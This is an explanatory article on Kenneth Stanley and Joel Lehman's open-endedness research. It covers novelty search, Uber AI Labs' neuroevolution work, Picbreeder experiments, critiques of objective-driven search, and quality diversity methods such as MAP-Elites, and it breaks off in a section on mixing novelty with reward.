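# Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman's open-endedness research at Uber AI Labs

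## The researchers, novelty search and the lab at Uber

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman are computer scientists who study open-endedness, the capacity of a process to keep producing new and interesting things without a fixed end point. Between late 2016 and 2020 they pursued it with Jeff Clune and other colleagues at Uber AI Labs, the ride-hailing company's artificial intelligence research group. Their work started from the claim that a program that pursues an ambitious goal by raising its score at every step will often get stuck, while one that searches for anything new will sometimes reach the goal sooner. At Uber they tried to build algorithms that would keep inventing new problems and their solutions.

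Most of this work predates large language models, but people who build search programs with them have had the same problem. *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that standard evolutionary search with a language model loses diversity across a wide range of scientific problems, and cites Lehman and Stanley on premature convergence. Google DeepMind's open-endedness team argued in a 2024 position paper that any artificial superhuman intelligence would need to be open-ended, as Tech Brew (2025) reported.

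### The people

Stanley earned a doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin in 2004 and became a professor at the University of Central Florida (UCF). By then he had helped invent NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), a method for evolving neural networks. In 2007 he and his students built Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by clicking on the ones they liked. According to Lila Sciences' *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026), a profile from Stanley's present employer, he once picked an image that looked like an alien face, and several generations later it had turned into a racing car. That surprise changed how he approached problems. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026) repeats the Picbreeder experiment with AI agents instead of human visitors.

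Lehman came to the field through NEAT, as he recounts in Imbue's interview *Joel Lehman, OpenAI*. As an undergraduate at Ohio State, he borrowed a library book on video game AI whose disc included a demonstration of NEAT evolving networks for minesweeping robots. He applied to UCF to work with Stanley, and his dissertation introduced novelty search, the algorithm behind most of the later work. The two then wrote a popular book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, which applies the argument about objectives beyond computing.

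Clune had a master's degree in philosophy and a doctorate in computer science from Michigan State, and was a professor at the University of Wyoming when the Uber lab began. In 2015, he and Jean-Baptiste Mouret had introduced MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best solution of each of many kinds. Clune and Stanley shared senior authorship of several of the lab's main papers.

### Evolution as a way of searching

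An evolutionary algorithm scores each candidate solution in a population, copies the better ones with small random changes (mutations) and drops the rest. It repeats this process with the copies over many generations. The score normally measures progress towards an objective, such as how far a simulated robot walks. In neuroevolution, the candidates are neural networks, and mutation changes their weights, which are the strengths of the connections between neurons. NEAT also changes the wiring, starting with very small networks and adding neurons and connections over time. Most machine learning instead trains networks by gradient descent, which calculates the direction in which to change each weight to reduce the error.

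Open-endedness is harder to define, and its advocates usually begin with the example of life on Earth. In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) asked readers to think of evolution as a single run of an algorithm that has kept producing new things for billions of years. Ordinary evolutionary algorithms converge on an answer or stop producing anything new within days. Lehman's rough test for the goal, given in the Imbue interview, is whether a program left running for a billion years would keep surprising its owner.

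### Novelty search, step by step

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gave the full account of novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley had first described in 2008. They were worried about deception, where improving the score leads the search away from the goal. Their example is the Chinese finger trap, where pulling the fingers apart fails and the way out begins with pushing them together. Pushing is a stepping stone, an intermediate result that makes a later one reachable, but a score based on the distance between the fingers would penalize it. Since nobody knows in advance which results will be stepping stones, they proposed rewarding anything new and leaving the objective out of selection.

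The procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose a behaviour characterisation, meaning the features by which to compare two behaviours. For a walking robot this might be the spot where it ends up.
2. Run every candidate and record its behaviour.
3. Score each candidate by how far its behaviour lies from the most similar ones, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier candidates.
4. Add a candidate to the archive if its score exceeds a set threshold. It stays there for good.
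5. Let the highest scorers reproduce with mutations, and return to step 2.

The program also checks whether any candidate happens to have met the goal, but only so that it knows when to stop. The score itself is an average distance:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $x$ is the candidate's behaviour, $\mu_i$ is its $i$-th nearest neighbour, dist measures the difference between two behaviours, and $k$ is a number the researcher chooses by experiment. A high $\rho$ means that few earlier candidates behaved similarly.

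Suppose a robot moves along a corridor with the goal at position 4, and its behaviour is the position where it stops. The archive holds robots that stopped at 0, 1, 2 and 9, $k$ is 2, and the example ignores the current population for simplicity. A robot that stops at 3 has its nearest neighbours at 2 and 1, so it scores (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. A robot that stops at 6 has its nearest neighbours at 9 and 2, so it scores (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5. Novelty search therefore favours the robot at 6, even though it stops two steps from the goal and the robot at 3 stops only one step away.

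If the threshold is 3, the robot at 6 enters the archive. The next robot to stop there has one neighbour at distance 0 and another at distance 3, so it scores only 1.5. A robot that stopped at 4 would score 2, even though the calculation doesn't use the goal.

Lehman and Stanley gave several reasons why novelty search is not just random wandering. The archive records where the search has been, so behaviours like earlier ones score low. Many different networks also produce the same behaviour, such as making a robot fall over, so there are far fewer behaviours to explore than networks. Once the search has used up the ways of falling over, a robot has to stay upright for a while to count as new. And because NEAT begins with small networks, simple behaviours tend to come before complicated ones.

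Novelty search depends heavily on how behaviour is characterised, however. Stopping position works in the corridor because the goal is itself a position. Recording the number of turns the robot made would have spread the search over differences that don't matter. The method beat selection for the objective in Lehman and Stanley's simulated mazes and walking task, but they did not present it as a solution to every problem. They recommended it for deceptive tasks where an intuitive characterisation exists and the task itself limits what a candidate can do.

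### From Geometric Intelligence to Uber

In 2015 Stanley co-founded the startup Geometric Intelligence with the psychologist Gary Marcus, the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani and Doug Bemis, who had a doctorate in neurolinguistics. Clune joined it as a senior leader. Uber bought the company in December 2016 and turned it into Uber AI Labs. Lehman was one of the lab's founding members.

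Evolution was only one of the lab's research areas. Stanley said in a 2017 interview with UCF that Marcus wanted to bring together fields that are rarely combined, at a time when most of machine learning was converging on deep learning, the training of large many-layered networks. Uber's interest was more practical, since dispatching cars and anticipating demand are machine learning problems on a very large scale. The company also wanted to compete with the biggest technology firms in the field.

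The neuroevolution group published five papers together on 18 December 2017, along with an overview by Stanley and Clune (2017), *Welcoming the Era of Deep Neuroevolution*. Early work on novelty search had used tiny networks (Lehman recalls about ten neurons), and it was far from clear that evolution could train networks as large as those used in deep learning. The first paper reported that a simple evolutionary algorithm had trained networks with more than four million weights to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. They played about as well as networks trained by leading methods of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. On the game Frostbite, the evolved network scored 10,500, while three rival methods scored under 1,000.

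That last comparison slightly overstates evolution's advantage. Random search, which tries out networks and keeps the best one, also beat all three rivals on Frostbite, though it didn't beat the evolutionary algorithm on any game. Part of the gap therefore comes from how badly the rivals did on Frostbite.

Another paper addressed the problem that random changes to a large network usually wreck it. The group measured how strongly each weight affected the network's output and mutated the sensitive ones more gently, which let them evolve networks of over a hundred layers. Two more papers examined evolution strategies (ES), an optimiser that perturbs a network's weights at random and moves them towards the perturbations that scored well. The group found that ES can cross a narrow gap of poor scores that stops ordinary gradient descent, but stalls where the path of good scores itself becomes narrow.

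The fifth paper is the most relevant to open-endedness because it added novelty search to ES. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to run as far forward as it could, with a trap in the way. ES alone never got out of the trap, but when agents were rewarded for behaving differently from the others, one learned to go around it. In an Atari game, ES got stuck on a strategy of never coming up for oxygen, and the added exploration fixed this too. Stanley and Clune noted that this happened with their own settings, and that the OpenAI team that had earlier applied ES to such games had not reported the problem. The result therefore shows that novelty can free a stuck search, but not how often a well-tuned search gets stuck.

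### The grand challenge and the search for recruits

On 19 December 2017, one day after the five papers, the technology publisher O'Reilly released the essay by Stanley, Lehman and Lisa Soros, who had worked with Stanley on the conditions for open-ended evolution. It is the closest thing the programme has to a manifesto. The three called open-endedness a grand challenge, alongside curing cancer and unifying physics, and complained that almost nobody had heard of it.

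Stanley and colleagues acknowledged that their own algorithms eventually run out of novelty. Novelty search has nothing new to find once it has reached every part of a maze, and there are only so many interesting ways to walk. They thought the algorithms needed a way to enlarge the space of possibilities while searching it. Trees, for example, evolved as a solution to the problem of survival, and their existence created an opportunity for giraffes. A fully open-ended system would have to generate new problems in this way as well as new solutions, and much of the lab's later work tried to do so.

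As an example of what such a system might need, the essay lists four conditions that Soros and Stanley had proposed in 2014. Individuals must meet a nontrivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce. New individuals should create new ways of meeting it. Individuals should decide for themselves how and where they interact with their world. Nothing should limit their potential size and complexity. Stanley had already relaxed the third condition by the time the essay came out, and all three writers warned against treating the list as dogma.

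Open-endedness researchers had no satisfactory way of telling when anyone had succeeded. Mark Bedau had introduced a set of measurements for this in 1992, and an artificial world called Geb passed the highest bar, yet it visibly came nowhere near nature. Stanley and colleagues suspected that the judgement is partly subjective, since a bicycle's gears count as an innovation only where there are hills that someone wants to climb. As they pointed out, AI has advanced without an agreed measure of intelligence, but AI researchers have had plenty of narrower benchmarks, and Stanley and colleagues conceded that open-endedness had none that the field agreed on.

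The three ended the essay by inviting anyone who could program to join the work, along with philosophers and artists. They asked recruits to build working demonstrations, because explaining evolution is not enough, and to judge their own results critically. They also started an online forum, hoping to attract people from deep learning and biology who would never have searched for "open-ended evolution".

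That older label belonged to artificial life, the field that builds lifelike systems in software. Its researchers had held specialist workshops on open-ended evolution at their conferences in 2015 and 2016, and the essay directed newcomers to the report, papers and recorded talks. In 2019, Clune, Lehman and Stanley addressed the machine learning field itself with a half-day tutorial at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of its main conferences.

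The ICML tutorial *Recent Advances in Population-Based Search for Deep Neural Networks* made more modest proposals than the essay had, and researchers could adopt any of them without giving up gradient descent. According to the abstract, the speakers wanted researchers to search for diversity among behaviours rather than among network weights, to consider algorithms that invent challenges while learning to solve them, and to try indirect encoding, in which one network holds the instructions for building a larger one. They closed with hybrids of these methods and mainstream machine learning.

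Stanley presented the larger claim to a broader audience of practitioners on 12 September 2019, in a twenty-minute talk at an O'Reilly conference. The programme entry, O'Reilly's *Kenneth Stanley* (2019), describes open-endedness as a second kind of learning, alongside problem solving, in which algorithms keep inventing and solving more complex tasks.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) wrote in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that questions from artificial life were beginning to influence machine learning. They cited three recent works, one from their own lab, as evidence that researchers were actively exploring these questions.

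### The end of the lab, and the teams that followed

The lab's releases in 2018 included Differentiable Plasticity, VINE and Go-Explore. In 2019 they included POET (the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), the Atari Model Zoo and Generative Teaching Networks, and in 2020, Enhanced POET, Synthetic Petri Dish and Fiber.

Uber announced on 18 May 2020 that it was closing AI Labs, for financial reasons. Abril (2020), in *Uber’s new plan*, reported that rides had fallen by 80% in April because of the coronavirus pandemic and that the company had lost $8.5 billion the year before. Uber cut 6,700 jobs, about a quarter of its workforce, in two rounds of layoffs in May, and the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told employees that the company would concentrate on its core business of rides and deliveries. Clune had already left. *Jeff Clune CV* dates the Uber post to 2017–2019 and a post as research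 team leader at OpenAI to 2020–2022. Stanley and Lehman also moved to OpenAI. Some of the lab's work appeared after it closed, including a paper on Go-Explore in *Nature* in 2021.

Stanley led an open-endedness team at OpenAI. He and Lehman worked there with colleagues on *Evolution through Large Models*, a method in which a language model proposes changes to existing programs. A model that has learned from human code can suggest changes that are likely to be useful, whereas random mutations usually break a program. Stanley then co-founded Maven, a social network designed to encourage chance encounters instead of rewarding popularity. He, Lehman and Clune continued to write papers together. In January 2026 Clune co-founded Recursive, a company that applies open-ended methods to AI systems that improve themselves.

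Stanley joined Lila Sciences in 2025. The company runs automated laboratories and wants AI to carry out the whole scientific method in them. Lehman was one of his first hires, and by September 2026 the open-endedness team had nine members. One of them, Joel Simon, is designing software that tracks the ideas a language model has already suggested and prompts it for different ones. This works like the archive in novelty search, but it stores ideas instead of robot positions. Unlike the Uber group, the team can test its methods on physical problems, such as mRNA medicines and quantum dots, the tiny crystals used in electronics.

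Lehman told Lila Sciences that Uber and OpenAI had treated open-endedness as "an interesting side quest", and called the fit at Lila rare. The remark appeared on his employer's own blog, so it may be biased. But it matches what happened at Uber, which paid for experiments on hundreds or even thousands of processors at a time and then shut the lab when money ran short. In the same profile, Lila promised a batch of papers for the fall of 2026 and a white paper on generating ideas, judging how interesting they are, exploring how models represent them internally, and automating the full cycle of hypothesis and experiment. Neither seems to have come out by early December.

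## Whether objectives mislead search

Novelty search gave Lehman and Stanley a way to test a much broader argument about ambitious goals, which they made in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011).

1. Search can't reach a distant goal in one move, so it has to pass through stepping stones.
2. The stepping stones often look nothing like the goal. The flatworms among our ancestors, for instance, looked nothing like humans.
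3. An objective rewards candidates for being close to the goal, so selection throws away stepping stones that seem far from it.
4. The more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to recognise its stepping stones in advance.

The score therefore becomes less useful as the objective becomes more ambitious. Stanley and Lehman write, "Most ambitious objectives do not illuminate a path to themselves".

Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive when a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the objective fails to solve it in a reasonable time. This definition counts every such failure as deception, whatever caused it, so experiments are needed to find out how often stepping stones look wrong when judged by the objective. To show that the objective is at fault, researchers have to keep the algorithm the same and change only what it selects for.

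Lehman and Stanley also argue from natural evolution. Large animals reproduce more slowly than bacteria, so a process that only maximised reproduction would have been unlikely to produce them. They attribute large animals to the discovery of new ways of living, a view they admit is controversial among biologists.

Stanley and Lehman accept objectives for modest goals, where a higher score still means the search is getting closer, and for refining a rough solution that novelty search has found. They concede that novelty search can't reliably reach a specific distant goal, but they make the stronger claim that perhaps no method can, and that a search without a fixed goal will at least find other valuable things.

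Some people object that novelty is itself an objective. Lehman and Stanley reply that an objective describes where the search should go, whereas novelty depends on where the search has already been and constantly changes. The dispute is mostly about the word "objective", since their argument depends only on the difference between the two kinds of reward.

### Mazes and walking robots

Lehman and Stanley introduced the maze test in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008), and their 2011 journal paper added a walking task and several controls. The mazes were deceptive because they had dead ends near the goal. The robot had six sensors for the distance to walls and four for the direction of the goal, and NEAT evolved its neural network with the same settings throughout. One version of the search selected robots that ended close to the goal, another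 selected robots that ended far from where others had ended, and a third chose parents at random.

| Task | Runs per method | Novelty search | Objective | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 40 | 40 solved, after 18,274 evaluations on average | 40 solved, after 56,334 | 21 solved |
| Hard maze | 40 | 39 solved, after 35,109 on average | 3 solved | 4 solved |
| Hard maze with two outer walls removed | 100 | 5 solved | 2 solved | not reported |
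| Walking for 15 seconds | 50 | 4.04 m on average, best 13.7 m | 2.88 m on average, best 6.8 m | not reported |

Each maze run could use up to 250,000 evaluations, each a single trial of one robot. In the hard maze, selecting for the objective worked no better than choosing parents at random. Since only the selection rule differed, this is good evidence that the objective score misled the search.

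The walking robot could sense only whether each foot was touching the ground. More than 40% of the objective-driven runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps, while 80% of the novelty search runs found a rhythmic gait. In both the walking task and the medium maze, novelty search produced networks with about a third as many connections as objective-driven search did.

To test how search performs as goals become more ambitious, Lehman and Stanley generated 360 more mazes at random. They measured difficulty by the length of the shortest path to the goal, and this time they evolved small programs instead of networks. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than objective-based search, but both did worse as the path grew longer, and neither reliably solved more than a few mazes with a path longer than 80.

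This supports the claim that distant goals are hard to reach on purpose. It's weaker evidence that the objective loses its value faster than novelty does. The statistical test they report compares the heights of the two performance lines, but showing a faster loss would require comparing their slopes.

### Objections to the maze results

Novelty search depends on the researcher's choice of behaviour characterisation, and critics can say that comparing maze robots by their final position smuggles in the answer. Lehman and Stanley reply that the objective used the same information. (In the walking task it didn't quite: novelty search also saw where the robot was at each second.)

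They also made the measure of novelty less precise by laying a grid over the hard maze and treating all robots in the same square as identical. Novelty search still solved the maze. Across 24 grid sizes, only four of 960 runs failed to finish within 500,000 evaluations. This shows that the measure needn't be precise, but every version still recorded position, so it doesn't show that the choice of measure is unimportant.

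Better evidence comes from another of their controls, in which they described each robot only by its score on the objective and rewarded unusual scores instead of high ones. This solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, compared with three when the search maximised the same score. The algorithm had no extra knowledge of the task, so the improvement must have come from how it used the score. Still, novelty search solved the maze in 39 runs when it used a well-chosen description, so most of its success there depended on that description.

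A second worry is that novelty search will search endlessly without solving the task when there are too many ways to be different. Lehman and Stanley tested this by recording the robot's position 200 times per trial, which gives 400 numbers to compare, and performance hardly changed. But the maze walls still limited where a robot could go. When they removed two outer walls, robots could do something new just by leaving in a slightly different direction, and novelty search solved the maze only five times in 100.

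Stanley and Lehman reply that searching for the objective did no better in open space, with two successes. That's true, but it doesn't show that novelty search works in such spaces. They suggested rewarding novelty only in behaviours that meet some minimal criterion, and later quality diversity algorithms went back to selecting partly for performance.

The most serious challenge comes from people who kept the objective and changed how they used it. Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, split the score for a deceptive maze into as many as 64 parts, each counting the progress a robot made in one region. They then used lexicase selection, which works like this:

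- Put the partial objectives in a random order.
- Keep only the candidates that do best on the first one.
- Among those, keep the best on the next, and continue until one candidate is left or the objectives run out.
- Shuffle the order again before choosing the next parent.

A robot that does unusually well in one corner of the maze can therefore become a parent even if its total score is poor. Over ten runs per method, every version that split the score into more than one objective found a way to the goal, while the version with a single total score did not. The split versions also beat Clune and Mouret's MAP-Elites. On the knight's tour, a puzzle in which a chess knight must visit every square exactly once, the split versions beat MAP-Elites when the score had 16 or 64 parts.

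Lehman and Stanley had already written that splitting an objective can make a problem easier or harder and doesn't remove deception. They also cited a theorem that no search method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems, so no way of dealing with deception can work on every problem. But the theorem also applies to novelty search.

Boldi and colleagues also tried splitting the score by time, since dividing a maze into regions could reintroduce knowledge of position. This worked about as well on the deceptive maze. They didn't compare their method with novelty search, so it's unclear which works better. But their results undercut the advice at the end of Lehman and Stanley's paper, that to achieve your highest goals "you must be willing to abandon them". A single total score misled the search in this maze too, but the objective still contained the information needed to solve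 it.

### Picbreeder and the skull

Mazes are weak evidence on whether stepping stones usually resemble the goal, because the researchers design the dead ends. Picbreeder is better evidence. Its users saw 15 images at a time, chose parents for the next set, and could publish the result. In *Picbreeder*, Secretan, Beato and colleagues stress that users could also continue from images others had published. After seven years there were almost 10,000 images by more than 1,000 users, according to Stanley's *The Picbreeder Experiment*.

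Lehman and Stanley say that most of the site's complex images, like the car that descended from an alien face, have ancestors that look unlike them, although they judged resemblance by eye. The ancestors of the site's best-known image, a skull, include a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traced a line of published images from a face through an eye and a frog to a car. Users who set out to breed a particular thing were often frustrated.

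Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested this experimentally in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*. They took six images that people had bred on the site and used the same algorithm to evolve them again, replacing the human user with a score for similarity to the target image. They did 20 runs for each target, each lasting up to 30,000 generations.

| Target | Successful runs out of 20 | Generations in the original discovery |
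|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 1 |
| Crescent | 11 | 12 |
| Eye | 1 | 12 |
| Warp | 0 | 5 |
| Butterfly | 0 | 90 |
| Skull | 0 | 74 |

The algorithm was capable of producing these images, since it had already done so. Woolley and Stanley answer the objection that the similarity score was poor by arguing that a better one would have made things worse, because it would have penalised the doughnut even more heavily for not looking like a skull.

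The comparison makes Picbreeder's search look more efficient than it was. A failed run tried about 4.5 million images, whereas the 74 generations that led to the skull contained about 1,100, but the smaller figure leaves out everything else people were breeding at the time. Earle and colleagues report an average session of about 22 generations and 9,758 published images, which comes to roughly 3.2 million images viewed across the site. A second Picbreeder probably wouldn't find the same skull either.

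Woolley and Stanley accept this last point, and argue that we should judge an algorithm by whether it keeps finding interesting things, not by whether it can find a particular one again. Picbreeder did very well by that measure, since its 3.2 million images included many interesting ones. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of evolution has difficulty reaching a preset target, but it can't show that someone who wants an image of a skull should stop looking for one.

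### Reaching the skull directly

Gradient descent can produce the skull directly. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues, including Lehman and Stanley, trained a network to reproduce it, and the copy looked identical. They first had to rearrange the evolved network into regular layers, because gradient descent failed on the original wiring.

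Lehman and Stanley attributed deception to the objective function, not the algorithm. Here, however, a different algorithm reached the same target. Woolley and Stanley's failures are therefore evidence about an objective combined with random mutation, and extending the argument to gradient descent would require further evidence. A defender could answer that an image known pixel by pixel is hardly an ambitious goal.

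Kumar and colleagues studied a different drawback of aiming at a target. Each Picbreeder network takes the coordinates of a point and calculates its colour, so each neuron's activity can also be drawn as an image. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, the two sides don't become symmetrical until the final layer, and the images from earlier neurons are patchy and disordered.

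They then changed one weight at a time. Changing some of the evolved network's weights opened the mouth or made an eye wink, while changing a weight in the copy just distorted the picture.

They therefore propose the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, training a network towards one fixed objective tends to split a single concept into disconnected pieces (fracture) and make features interfere when they should be independent (entanglement). This extends the original argument to searches that reach their objective, since the result may still be a poor stepping stone to anything else.

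The evidence for this in image networks is striking but narrow. The main comparison uses an image of one skull, with two other images as support, and much of the analysis is done by eye. A network trained on a single image also has no examples from which to learn that mouths open. Kumar and colleagues suggest training on many skulls to see whether the problem disappears.

It is also unclear whether the objective or gradient descent is responsible for the messier networks. NEAT starts with small networks, which could by itself produce tidier results. Woolley and Stanley's study suggests that the objective is at least partly responsible, because they also used NEAT and their successful copies were still bloated. Their copies of the crescent averaged 26.4 connections, compared with seven in the original.

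The extension to large language models is more speculative. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, which Kumar and colleagues take as a sign that it had learned addition in separate pieces. GPT-4 got both right. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the fracture may still be there, hidden by better coverage, as it is in the network that copies the skull perfectly. That's possible, but then correct answers can't count against the hypothesis, and testing it would require examining the networks themselves.

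### AI agents in place of people

Picbreeder had no overall target and relied on human users, and it's hard to tell which mattered more. Earle and colleagues helped separate the two by rebuilding the site and replacing its users with vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. In each session an agent started from a published image or a random set, chose parents for 20 generations and published one result. Most experiments used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 2,000 sessions per run and six runs per setting.

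They measured how well the collection matched 1,824 common nouns, how varied the images looked, and how varied their descriptions were, with higher scores being better on all three.

| Who made the choices | Match to common nouns | Visual variety | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Agents, standard setting | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Agents with 1,000 different personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
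| Random choices | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

In the standard setting, the agents made images of recognisable things, but the images were barely more varied than chance. The agents published dozens of versions of the same fox or fishbone. Giving them different personalities helped a lot, though not always in the intended way. In a run with ten personalities, an agent told to look for the red of terracotta clay filled part of the collection with near-identical red squares. With 1,000 personalities, the agents scored slightly higher than people on variety of meaning, but 10–20% of those images were noisy patterns that probably inflated the score.

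So removing the target isn't enough. The search also needs a way to recognise promising stepping stones, and Lehman and Stanley don't explain in their argument how people do that. Sakana AI, whose researchers took part in the study, thinks people are better than AI models at noticing a lucky accident and pursuing it. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than its predecessor and kept returning to mushrooms. Both models have since been superseded, so repeating the study with newer ones might give a different result.

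The agents also had some goal, since they were instructed to evolve images that resemble familiar objects. One line of their images went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and finally a car. Most of those stepping stones are parts of cars, so an unlikely route like the one through a frog isn't always necessary.

The agents also evolved a skull, which allowed a small test of the 2025 hypothesis. Changing the weights of the skull's network altered the image smoothly and usually left a skull, but no single weight neatly controlled the mouth or an eye. This result fits the idea that searching without a fixed target gives tidier networks, but it doesn't rule out NEAT as the cause, because this network was also evolved with NEAT.

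### Science, institutions and planned projects

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman apply the argument to society. They point out that technology, mathematics and art have no agreed final goal, and that people advance them by building on whatever others have found. Computers, for example, depended on vacuum tubes, which nobody invented with computers in mind. They criticise schools that are guided by test scores and research funders who want stated aims and agreement among reviewers. They argue that funders should support some work because it's interesting, even when reviewers disagree about it.

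Experiments with a few simulated robots and a picture website are weak evidence for conclusions about research policy. The historical examples are also easy to pick selectively, and in many others people achieved an objective they had set in advance. The United States set out in 1961 to land people on the Moon and did so in 1969, and the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox succeeded.

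Stanley and Lehman can reply that such goals were only one step away. Both superpowers had sent a person into space before President Kennedy announced the goal of a Moon landing, and the smallpox vaccine was more than 150 years old when the intensified campaign began in 1967. But we can say this about any project once it has worked. If we judge how near a goal was only by whether the project succeeded, no planned project could count against the theory. Lehman and Stanley could measure the distance to the goal in the 360 mazes before the search began, but nobody has a comparable measure for a research programme.

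A more modest version of the argument avoids this problem by objecting only to a single aim imposed on everyone. Picbreeder's users often had aims of their own, and Lehman and Stanley say the same of inventors and artists, but no one imposed a common aim on them all. Under this version, a funder could still support a Moon programme but should avoid judging every project by its contribution to the same goal.

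## Quality diversity: many objectives at once

Quality diversity algorithms keep the objective, but each candidate competes only with others of its own kind, so the search returns the best solution it has found of each kind instead of a single best solution overall. This is a compromise between novelty search, which ignores the objective, and ordinary evolutionary search, which selects only for it. Researchers began combining the two partly because novelty search does badly when there are too many ways to be different.

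### Competing only with similar creatures

In *Evolving a Diversity of Virtual Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) wanted one run of evolution to produce many different simulated creatures that could all move. Selecting for distance travelled usually leaves a single body plan, because the body that moves most easily takes over. Evolution produces more variety when it selects for unusual bodies, but those creatures may not move at all.

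Rewarding both across the whole population doesn't fully solve the problem. A tall, light creature may never travel as far as a medium-sized one, so it keeps losing even if it is the best tall, light creature so far. Lehman and Stanley therefore made the competition local:

1. Describe each creature by its height, mass and number of active joints.
2. Find the 15 creatures with the most similar bodies.
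3. Give the creature a novelty score as in novelty search, but compare bodies instead of behaviour.
4. Give it a local competition score, which is the number of those 15 that it out-travels.
5. Favour creatures for reproduction if no other creature does at least as well on every score and better on one.

A creature that beats 12 of its 15 neighbours scores 12, whether it travelled two metres or two hundred. (All versions of the experiment also had a further score that protected unusual genetic encodings.)

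Lehman and Stanley compared four ways of selecting creatures, with 15 runs of each. Novelty combined with global competition produced the creatures that travelled farthest. Local competition did about as well on this measure as selecting for distance alone, and it covered the range of body types much better. It also came closest to the best known performance for each type. One typical run ended with a one-legged hopper, a heavy crab-like creature and two kinds of quadruped.

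Local competition increased variety at the expense of performance, since it didn't find the best traveller. But adding novelty to global competition produced better travellers than selecting for distance alone.

### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune's *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) replaced the neighbours with a fixed grid. The user chooses a score and a few features of interest, then divides each feature into ranges. Each combination of ranges is a cell, and each cell holds the best solution found so far with those features, called its elite.

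1. Generate some random solutions, measure them and put each in its cell, keeping only the best if several land in the same one.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a mutated copy of its elite.
3. Run the copy and record its score and features.
4. If the copy's cell is empty, put it there. If the cell is occupied, replace the occupant only if the copy has a higher score.
5. Return to step 2 until the time or computing budget runs out.

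Suppose the solutions are gaits for a walking robot, the score is the distance covered in ten seconds, and the features are how high the robot lifts its feet and how quickly it steps. After a while the grid might look like this, with distances in metres:

| | Slow steps | Medium steps | Quick steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low lift | 2.1 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Medium lift | 1.8 | empty | 4.2 |
| High lift | 0.9 | 1.2 | empty |

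The program happens to pick the 5.0-metre gait and mutates it. The new gait has a high lift and medium steps, and it covers 1.5 metres. The gait stored in that cell covers only 1.2 metres, so the new one replaces it, and the parent keeps its own cell. A search that compared all the gaits would probably have dropped the new one, since five of the seven stored gaits go farther. If the new gait had covered only 1.1 metres, the program would have discarded it. If it had combined a high lift with quick steps, it would have entered the empty cell however far it went.

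*GAE* (2026) gives a common measure of progress, the QD-score, which adds up the scores in all occupied cells. Here it rises from 18.6 to 18.9.

MAP-Elites produces variety without calculating novelty, because anything can enter an empty cell and every elite has the same chance of becoming a parent. The grid is both the population and the archive, so the program looks up one cell instead of searching for nearest neighbours.

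Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina. Across 20 runs per method, it filled more of the grid than ordinary evolution, novelty search with local competition or random sampling. It also found better individual networks than ordinary evolution, even though ordinary evolution selected only for performance.

They then traced the ancestors of four elites, and these lineages often passed through distant parts of the grid. A good solution for one cell could descend from a solution for a very different one. POET later used this effect by moving agents between problems. The result supports the stepping-stone argument, although this search used the objective at every step.

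The evidence was preliminary. Mouret and Clune released the paper as an early draft and planned to redo all the experiments. They couldn't explain why novelty search with local competition filled less of the grid than random sampling did, so it might have done better against their method with different settings. Their method also needs a large number of evaluations, as Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) note in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*.

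### Mixing novelty with reward at Uber

At Uber, Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried different mixtures of novelty and reward in evolution strategies (ES). Their update can be written as:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[w f_i + (1-w)N_i\right]\epsilon_i$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $\epsilon_i$ is one of $n$ random perturbations, $f_i$ is the reward it earned and $N_i$ is its novelty. The step size is $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the perturbations. The number $w$ decides how much the reward counts. Ordinary ES has $w = 1$, and the three new variants differ as follows:

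- **NS-ES** sets $w$ to 0, so it follows novelty alone.
- **NSR-ES** keeps $w$ at 0.5. It converts reward and novelty to ranks first, so that neither swamps the other.
- **NSRA-ES** starts at 1 and lowers $w$ by 0.05 whenever 50 generations pass without a new best reward. When a new best appears, it raises $w$ by the same amount.

Conti and colleagues classify the last two as quality diversity, although neither limits competition to similar candidates. They measured novelty by the humanoid's final position and, for Atari, by the contents of the console's memory at every step.

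The table gives median rewards over ten runs for the humanoid and five for the games. The trap was a three-sided enclosure just in front of the starting point.

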